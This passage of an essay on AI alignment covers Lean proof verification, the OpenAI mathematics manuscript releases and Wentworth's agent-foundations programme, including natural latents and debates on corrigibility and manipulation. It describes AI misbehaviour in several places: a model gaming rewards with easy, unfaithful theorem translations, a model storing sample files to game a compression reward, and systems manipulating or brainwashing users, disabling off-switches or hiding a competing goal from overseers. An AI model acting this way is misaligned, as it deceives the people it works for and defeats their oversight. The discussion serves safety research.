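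The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. If the person accidentally requires *n* to be both greater and less than 2, the theorem is true because no such *n* exists, and a model can prove it in a line or two. Rute similarly warns about inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem. Lean's conventions can also mislead a newcomer. Subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a claim that some difference is never negative may be trivially true.

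Comparator can't detect any of this, because it only checks that the submission proves the theorem in the challenge file. A person has to judge whether that theorem means what it should, which is usually far less work than checking the proof. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean, whereas a reader can understand the theorem itself at a glance. Results in newer fields are harder to review, since the statement may depend on dozens of definitions and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

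The risk grows when a model also translates the statement into Lean. If the model is rewarded for any proof that Lean accepts, it gains more from a translation that is easy to prove than from an accurate one. Developers can add a grader that judges whether the translation is faithful, but the grader's judgement is also a proxy. It is safer for people to write or approve the formal statement before the model looks for a proof.

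In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the problem may well be solved, but Lean has not checked the proof in the paper, which is the one most mathematicians would read.

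### OpenAI's October 2026 release

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten new results that the company published in August 2026. A model formalized all ten in Lean. Formalization was much less complete in the company's next large release, on October 6. That release contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems.

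About 42% of the main results in the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised fourteen more manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. Lean catches mistakes such as a wrong sign, provided that the Lean proof follows the written one.

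Outside review has been slow. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, thought only seven were relevant, and found only one that Lean had verified. Infobae's late November article still gives the figure of 42%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in the article that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in the proofs Lean hasn't checked. The early withdrawals don't give a reliable error rate for those proofs, because nobody has examined all of them with equal care.

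### Tasks with a checkable specification

The sorting function has a complete specification because somebody can say exactly which outputs are right, for every input, without asking how people will react to them. Many parts of other programs are similar. A developer can require a fast routine to give the same answers as a slow, simple one, or a compiler to preserve a program's meaning. For most tasks, a proof can establish only part of what people want:

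| Task | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of numbers | Every output is correct | Speed, unless the theorem includes it |
| Compress files | Decompressing always restores the original | How much smaller the files become |
| Write an email program | It never sends a message without a click on "send" | Whether people find it easy to use |
| Prove a new theorem | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it is interesting and well explained |
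| Advise a patient | Very little, such as that a dose stays below a fixed limit | Whether the advice is good |

Partial specifications are often useful because they limit the harm that flaws in the rest of the objective can cause. A compression program that leaves every file unchanged meets the requirement that the original be recoverable. The developer therefore has to reward small files as well, and the model might game that reward by storing the sample files inside the program. But the proof ensures that users lose no data, so the worst result is poor compression.

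The software problems in SWE-bench show why complete specifications are rare in everyday programming. The tests checked for names and features that the written requests didn't mention, so a solution could satisfy the request and still fail. Writing down every requirement might have taken longer than fixing the software. More time wouldn't be enough for an essay or medical advice, because nobody knows how to express the main requirement in a form a proof checker can use.

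Even in mathematics, automated checks are incomplete, because mathematicians want proofs partly to understand why something is true, and Lean doesn't measure understanding. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about a favourite problem. Training a model only on whether Lean accepts its proofs doesn't reward it for writing proofs that people can learn from.

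## Seeking exact definitions of human values and agency

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth proposes looking for the True Names of concepts, such as values and goals, that nobody can yet specify in a form a proof checker could use. Researchers call this work *agent foundations*, and it uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they pursue goals.

### The definitions Wentworth wants

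His list follows from the two ways in which he expects training on people's labels to fail. For cases where people label bad things as good, he suggests three kinds of definition that might help:

- The True Name of human values, if there is one.
- A *pointer* to human values, meaning a process that yields them without anyone having to write them down.
- A True Name for a substitute, such as "do what I mean" or *corrigibility*, which is roughly an AI system's disposition to accept correction and let people switch it off.

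A system may learn a goal that fits the labels only in training. Exact definitions of "optimizer" and "goal" would let researchers inspect the system for an internal optimizer with an unintended goal. Watching its behaviour isn't enough, since it may look fine until circumstances change.

Definitions of human values and agency depend on more basic concepts. In Wentworth's example, Alice and Bob both want an apple, and a programmer simulating them would have to define "wanting". One standard answer is that Alice maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But the function's inputs are variables in Alice's model of the world, so the programmer also has to define a world model and explain what makes one of its variables stand for an actual apple.

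One reader suggested that a programmer could avoid these problems by creating an object called "apple" and recording its owner. That works in a simulation, where the programmer decides what counts as an apple, but in the real world an AI system might satisfy a careless definition with a photograph of an apple.

Wentworth expects a True Name to appear in many instances of a concept, so he recommends comparing instances and looking for a formulation they share. Relationships with other concepts provide further evidence. For example, the stretch of a spring is one way to measure force, but people trust the modern definition largely because force equals mass times acceleration in many experiments.

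A definition of values is harder to test than a definition of force, which physicists could compare with pushes and pulls that anyone can feel. Testing a definition of values requires reliable examples of good outcomes, but Wentworth wants the definition partly because people don't label outcomes reliably.

### Markets as a pointer to value

Wentworth's example of a pointer is a competitive market in which nail makers have reputations. The value of a nail depends on many details of what people build and how. No planner has to work these out, because buyers who dislike one maker's nails can buy from another. The value is complicated, but the process that finds it has a fairly simple mathematical theory.

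In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Charlie Steiner objected that a nail factory's revenue tracks the quality of its nails only in circumstances close to today's, and that a clever enough owner or an irrational enough economy would stop revenue from tracking quality. Wentworth replied that his pointer is the whole system of competition and reputation, not one factory's revenue. He said that system has a mathematical theory, so people know when it will fail, including when an owner is clever enough to get around the market.

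This reply makes the example more useful, because the theory shows where problems could arise, but less encouraging, because a very capable AI system seems especially likely to break the assumption that nobody can outwit everyone else in the market. A market also responds only to people who can pay, so it reflects what buyers will pay for rather than everything people value.

### Natural latents

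The most developed result of Wentworth's programme concerns abstraction, the way minds summarize many details in a few concepts. Two people, or a person and an AI system, can make identical predictions while using different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one mind must have a counterpart in the other.

They represent a concept as a *latent*, an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent *Λ* is *natural* if it meets two conditions.

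*Mediation* requires the parts to be independent given the latent:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *λ*) = *P*(*x*₁ | *λ*) *P*(*x*₂ | *λ*)

Once somebody knows the latent, seeing one part reveals nothing more about the other.

*Redundancy* requires each part to determine the latent by itself:

*Λ* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so measuring either one gives the temperature of both. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region reveals nothing more about the motion in the other.

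Redundancy rarely holds exactly, so the approximate version requires only that little uncertainty about the latent remains after seeing any one part. *H*(*Λ* | *X*₁) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains after seeing the first part. Approximate mediation limits the information that the parts still share once the latent is known.

### A biased coin

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 60% of the time, and the other lands heads 40% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches, and the latent is the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once the kind is known. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches:

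| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the kind of coin after one batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 bits |
| 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.000000002 bits |

Before any flips, the uncertainty about the kind of coin is one bit. A single flip hardly reduces it, so the kind of coin isn't a natural latent over single flips, but it is very nearly a natural latent over batches of 1,000 flips.

Wentworth and Lorell discuss a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and two batches of 1,000 flips. There are two obvious candidates for a natural latent, but neither works:

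- The exact bias mediates, but it isn't redundant, since one batch locates it only to within a percentage point or two.
- Whether a batch has more heads or tails is nearly redundant, since two batches disagree less than 2% of the time. But it doesn't mediate. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only about 0.9 of them.

### Translating one agent's concepts into another's

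Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a latent that mediates between the parts of a system determines any latent that is redundant across those parts. The parts can share information only through the mediator, and each part contains the redundant latent, so the mediator must contain it too.

The theorem survives approximation because the errors only add up. Let *Λ* be the mediator and *Λ*′ the redundant latent. Let *ε*₀ be the information that the parts still share once *Λ* is known, and let *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ be the uncertainty about *Λ*′ after seeing the first or the second part. Then

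*H*(*Λ*′ | *Λ*) ≤ *ε*₀ + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂

The proof for two parts takes two steps. If somebody already knows *Λ*, then learning *X*₁ as well leaves at most *ε*₁ bits of uncertainty about *Λ*′, so

*H*(*Λ*′ | *Λ*) ≤ *I*(*Λ*′; *X*₁ | *Λ*) + *ε*₁

But *X*₁ can't reveal much about *Λ*′ that *Λ* doesn't. It shares only *ε*₀ bits with *X*₂ once *Λ* is known, and *X*₂ determines *Λ*′ to within *ε*₂ bits:

*I*(*Λ*′; *X*₁ | *Λ*) ≤ *ε*₀ + *ε*₂

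In the coin example where any bias is possible, this bound means that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

To apply the theorem to translation, suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, and each has a latent that mediates between the parts. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses. If and only if her latent is natural, she can be certain that Bob's determines it.

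The "if" half follows directly from the theorem, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if" half, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. By the same argument with *X*₂ as Bob's latent, it must also be a function of *X*₂, so it is redundant.

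Suppose there are two kinds of coin, flipped in batches of 100. Alice thinks in terms of the kind of coin, and Bob uses some other exact mediator, such as the coin's weighting together with the year it was minted. Bob's latent leaves at most 0.17 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, so someone who knows his can guess the kind of coin correctly at least 91% of the time. There is no such guarantee for guessing Bob's latent from Alice's, because his may contain much that hers lacks. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

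### What the theorem leaves open

Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some function of one part always equals some function of the other and the parts are otherwise independent. They expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

The theorem also doesn't show that any particular human concept is natural. Wentworth and Lorell cite three pieces of evidence that different minds share concepts: babies learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find recognizable concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to converge on similar internal representations. This makes it plausible that an AI system would have concepts close to "tree" or "bicycle". It is weaker evidence about "harm" or "a good life", because people themselves disagree about those concepts.

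Even when a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's is certain to exist, it may require a calculation that nobody knows how to do.

The most serious gap is that the approximate conditions limit uncertainty only on average, over the probabilities that Alice and Bob share, while an optimizer can seek out rare cases. If their concepts of a healthy patient differ in one case out of a million, knowing Bob's verdict leaves about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, which is an excellent approximation by this measure. But an AI system searching for the outcome that scores highest by Bob's concept could still choose that one case, as in the earlier example of a million plans. A strong optimizer may also produce situations to which Alice and Bob would have given almost no probability. An approximate natural latent could help people tell an AI system what they mean, but the theorem doesn't show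 that it is a True Name in Wentworth's sense.

### Whether human values have an exact definition

Steiner doubts that an exact definition exists. He counts some of his intuitions as real values and others as biases, but the line he draws between them is messy. He expects a pointer to his values to be messy too, because it has to depend on that line.

Wentworth replied that a subject can look messy just because nobody has understood it yet. He expects that most people before the mid-20th century would have called markets inherently messy. As a student he thought the same of biology, but later decided he was wrong. He accepts that repeated failure by many capable people with strong incentives would be evidence of real messiness, but he thinks few people have the skill to find True Names, so there is little such evidence so far.

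He also offered a more speculative argument that whatever lacks simple structure behaves like noise, which is itself simple to describe. If billions of butterflies could each redirect a hurricane by flapping their wings, measuring a million of them would barely help predict the hurricane's course, and pure noise would be a good model of their effect.

Steiner answered that a messy room has structure, but not structure that is easy to use. He compared three possibilities for a string of a billion bits that compresses to a hundred million. In the first, a few simple rules explain most of the string, and the rest is noise. In the second, a few simple rules explain some of it, somewhat less simple rules explain more, and so on. In the third, most of the hundred million bits are large, interdependent programs whose output would change completely if a few bits were altered.

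Wentworth's argument about noise doesn't address the last possibility. A string that can't be compressed further looks random, but each bit may still matter. A cipher key is random, for example, but it won't decrypt the message if one bit is wrong. If a person's values depend on many particular facts about their upbringing and culture, a statistical description of those facts won't specify what the person values.

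Steiner also denies that anyone has a unique set of True Values. To infer values from what people do, someone has to choose how to model them as having beliefs and desires, how to settle their inconsistencies, and how to extend their preferences to unfamiliar situations. Different reasonable choices give different answers. One reader replied that this shows only that the right values are hard to infer, not that there are none. Steiner explained that he was mainly criticizing the idea that people have a utility function and that anyone can grade an AI system by comparing its results with that function.

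The programme could still succeed if several definitions of human values were acceptable, since one that held up under optimization would be enough. But researchers would lose a standard for judging whether a definition had failed. Everyone agrees that a security criterion was wrong when an adversary reads a secret, but people who chose different definitions of human values might disagree about whether anything has gone wrong when an AI system produces a strange future.

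### What to do with inconsistent preferences

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems designed to work like brains, raised a different problem in the same discussion. He thinks it is easy enough to point to a person's preferences as a whole, and that scientists may one day describe how the brain forms them. But the preferences contradict one another, are easy to manipulate and are a poor guide in new situations. Some may concern things that don't exist, such as ghosts. Even if scientists knew all of these preferences, somebody would still have to decide what an AI system should do.

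Asking the person may not settle the question, since they may not know the answer or may later regret the one they gave. An AI system that did whatever the person would endorse in hindsight would have an incentive to brainwash them into endorsing what it did.

One reader tried to combine the two standards. The AI system would predict what he would do without it and consider small variations on that course. It would score each variation by the approval of his present self or his later self, whichever was lower, and recommend the one with the highest score. He admitted that this draft had many flaws. A series of steps that each seemed reasonable might turn him into a different person who was glad of the change.

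Byrnes's objection holds even if human values turn out to have a neat structure, because no measurement can determine which of two conflicting wishes should take priority. People could still define values exactly by choosing a rule for resolving such conflicts and stating it precisely, just as a legislature can adopt an exact voting rule without proving it is the only fair one. But the definition would then depend on their choice of rule, so the usual tests for a True Name couldn't show that they had chosen the right one.

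### Whether corrigibility and manipulation have True Names

Another possible target is corrigibility, which requires only that an AI system accept correction. But a system could keep people from switching it off by disabling the switch or by talking them out of using it, so a definition of corrigibility has to separate manipulation from honest advice. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has found a way to do this, and guesses that no useful True Name exists.

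Byrnes begins with the ordinary idea of manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as uncaused, which Byrnes considers scientifically wrong because everything a person wants has earlier causes, including what other people have told them. He expects an AI system that models people well to represent them as one more physical system that responds to interventions, and he doubts that a concept built on uncaused choice would restrain it.

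He then reviews possible replacements:

| Proposed condition | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Leave people's wishes as they would have been without the AI system | True information can change wishes too |
| Leave people able to pursue goals in ways that are hard to predict | A brainwashed person can pursue the new goal cleverly |
| Inform people without aiming at what they end up wanting | A good explanation has to aim at understanding, which affects what people want |
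| Keep the system's impact small | Good advice can also have a large impact |
| Move people towards what they would conclude after ideal reflection | Worth considering, but reflection may have no definite result, and he doesn't know how to train a system to want this |

Max Harms had suggested, as a stopgap, the condition about leaving wishes unchanged. After Harms replied, Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection to the condition.

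Some readers thought Byrnes had overemphasized free will. One described deception without mentioning free will, as communicating falsehoods that predictably lead someone else to act on wrong beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver. Another pointed out that control theory can be used to define exactly what it means for a system to steer towards something. Byrnes agreed that a confused everyday concept can have a related concept that is exact. He said he had discussed free will only to show that a True Name might not exist, and that his main argument was that the replacements fail.

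That failure is moderate evidence that a definition will be hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exists, because the list covers only what a few researchers have proposed.

Wentworth replied with what he called the best argument he knows that corrigibility has a True Name. He thinks general intelligence probably works by dividing problems into subproblems and passing these to similar modules. A module working on one subproblem could often do better by taking over the modules working on others. If this happened all the time, the system could never solve anything complicated. A capable system must therefore have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating each other, and different systems might arrive at the same one. Wentworth admitted that the argument doesn't show what that method is.

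Byrnes doubts that minds have such modules. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where a person focuses on one area while the rest stays in the background. Someone drying a sweater for an evening out still has the evening in mind, so they avoid heat that would ruin it. Wentworth answers that people do lose sight of their larger goals and get caught up in a subgoal. Byrnes agrees, but says that they later notice the failure, feel bad about it and learn from it.

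Even if Wentworth is right about modules, he may have solved only the easier problem. A module receives its subgoal from the rest of the system, so "manipulation" can mean replacing the assigned subgoal with another. Nobody assigns goals to people, who often work out what they want by talking to others. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI system that wants only paperclips can protect that goal from interference without having to decide which changes to its goals would be improvements.

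### Whether researchers can find definitions without experiments

Another objection is that secrecy is an unrepresentative example. One reader of Wentworth's post compared the radio leak to containing a hostile AI system, whereas alignment aims to build a system that is on people's side. Another suggested judging the idea by a range of cases. Wentworth's own examples include temperature, pressure, mass, electric charge, probability and causality, all of which he says were once vague intuitions.

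The list shows that people have made vague concepts exact many times. But the list contains only successes, so it can't show how often attempts to define a concept exactly succeed. Definitions in physics also mostly had to hold across natural conditions, not against someone searching for an exception. Even a much longer list would be compatible with Steiner's doubts about values.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends looking for definitions mainly by thinking and proving theorems. He says it is hard even to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building them to find out how they behave would be too dangerous. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only understanding.

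Altair's model is the theory of computation. People worked out much of what computers can and can't do before anyone had built a general-purpose one, and they are doing the same for quantum computers. Altair believes Alan Turing developed the theory to build better computers. Two commenters thought Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. If the commenters are right, the history shows that an abstract definition can turn out to be useful, but not that people can deliberately find one for a practical purpose.

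The longest criticism came from an anonymous commenter, who argued that for every simple mathematical model that captures something real, vastly more look just as elegant but capture nothing real. People remember the successes and forget the rest, so the theory of computation may be an unusual case. The commenter added that researchers could test their ideas on humans and existing AI systems, and asked why a theory that applied to neither should apply to the first powerful AI systems.

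Another commenter, aysja, replied that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many of the most important concepts in science, including relativity, information theory and Turing machines. A low success rate can be worth accepting if the successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that scientists had then tested and corrected these ideas by experiment.

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, because both study extreme cases that nobody can observe. Altair rejected the comparison. He wants a theory of agency in general that makes testable predictions about current systems, but after about three years he has nothing to test yet. Cole Wyeth gave an example in this spirit. He had expected language models to do reasonably well at a very general prediction task from theoretical computer science without further training. He said they did, but called the evidence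 very loose.

Mateusz Bagiński considers it an open question whether the theory of agents will resemble the theory of computation or the study of complex systems, in which researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. The anonymous critic had quoted Richard Ngo against physics-like theories of intelligence, but Ngo wrote that he had since changed his mind and now thinks people should treat even ethics and sociology much more like physics.

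In June 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that the common compromise position, that agent foundations "needs more empirical grounding", makes no sense. According to the post, either there is a self-contained theory of agency, like the theory of computation, and it needs no experiments, or there is no coherent subject and experimenters should study something else. The same writer argued separately that people who agree the field contains a lot of bad work may do so for opposite reasons, with some seeing that work as a sign that the field is empty and others as the normal false starts of a young field.

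One reader replied that a theory meant to solve alignment has to describe the AI systems people actually have. The writer agreed this would be the most satisfying result, but thought people might avoid some dangers by understanding agents that are structurally simpler yet more powerful.

The June argument may be right about a finished theory, but it doesn't help anyone choose between unfinished ones. Zero correlation and zero mutual information are both exact definitions, and theorems about either can be proved without experiments. The engineers in Wentworth's example learned they had chosen the wrong one when an adversary read the signal. Experiments on current AI systems could similarly show that a proposed definition of "goal" misses something important, even if they couldn't prove that the definition will hold for more capable systems. The June writer allows for such work but places it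 outside the field. Altair also says he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, so he and his critics disagree mostly about when to start testing.

### Whether a definition has to withstand strong optimization

Alex Turner raised a different objection in November 2022, arguing that alignment doesn't require a grader that can withstand optimization. An AI system that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score needs an almost perfect grader, but an aligned agent doesn't have to work this way.

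A father who cares about his daughter thinks of a few things that might help her and does one of them. He doesn't search for the action that would most convince him she is happy, because that search might lead him to a drug or a comforting lie. His judgement has flaws that an adversary could exploit, but he has no wish to exploit them himself. If an AI system cared about people in this way, nobody would have to write a definition that could withstand its full intelligence.

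This objection is to the assumption that an AI system will optimize as hard as it can against whatever standard people give it. It could therefore hold even if human values have a True Name that somebody could find.

But it moves part of the difficulty to training. Developers have to produce a system that cares about the right things, and they usually do so by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Training is a search, and it can favour a system that cares about the score. The father's habits also protect him partly because he considers few options. An agent that considered every possible plan might choose a disastrous one because it misjudged that plan, without any wish to fool itself.

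In February 2023, another LessWrong post asked whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust, that is, whether they must hold even when somebody searches for ways to break them. The answer depends on who is searching. Outsiders will look for prompts that make a system misbehave, so its refusals have to survive deliberate attack even if the system has good goals. A system that tries to keep its own safeguards working puts much less pressure on them and may help to repair them. A year earlier, a reader of Wentworth's post had made a similar suggestion, hoping that developers could build systems that use their abilities to keep the plan on course, so that nobody exploits every small flaw. Developers would still need a reliable method for building such systems.

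In the 2026 discussion of manipulation, one reader proposed telling a corrigible AI system not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to report anything the user might object to. Another replied that if the system also had a slight preference for a future full of pink ponies, it might influence the user in ways that he would accept at each step but that would horrify him if he saw the whole plan. It might also keep him from asking the question that would expose the plan. The first reader answered that a system that truly wanted to follow instructions would use its full intelligence to avoid this.

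Both are right about the system they have in mind. A system with no competing goal has little reason to look for gaps in the user's idea of manipulation, so an approximate idea may be enough. For a very intelligent system with even a slight competing goal, the same idea is a proxy under strong optimization. Developers can't easily tell which kind of system they have built. Exact definitions of "goal" and "optimizer" might help them find out, as Wentworth proposed. Even approximate definitions could help developers inspect the system, as long as they don't also train it to pass the inspection.
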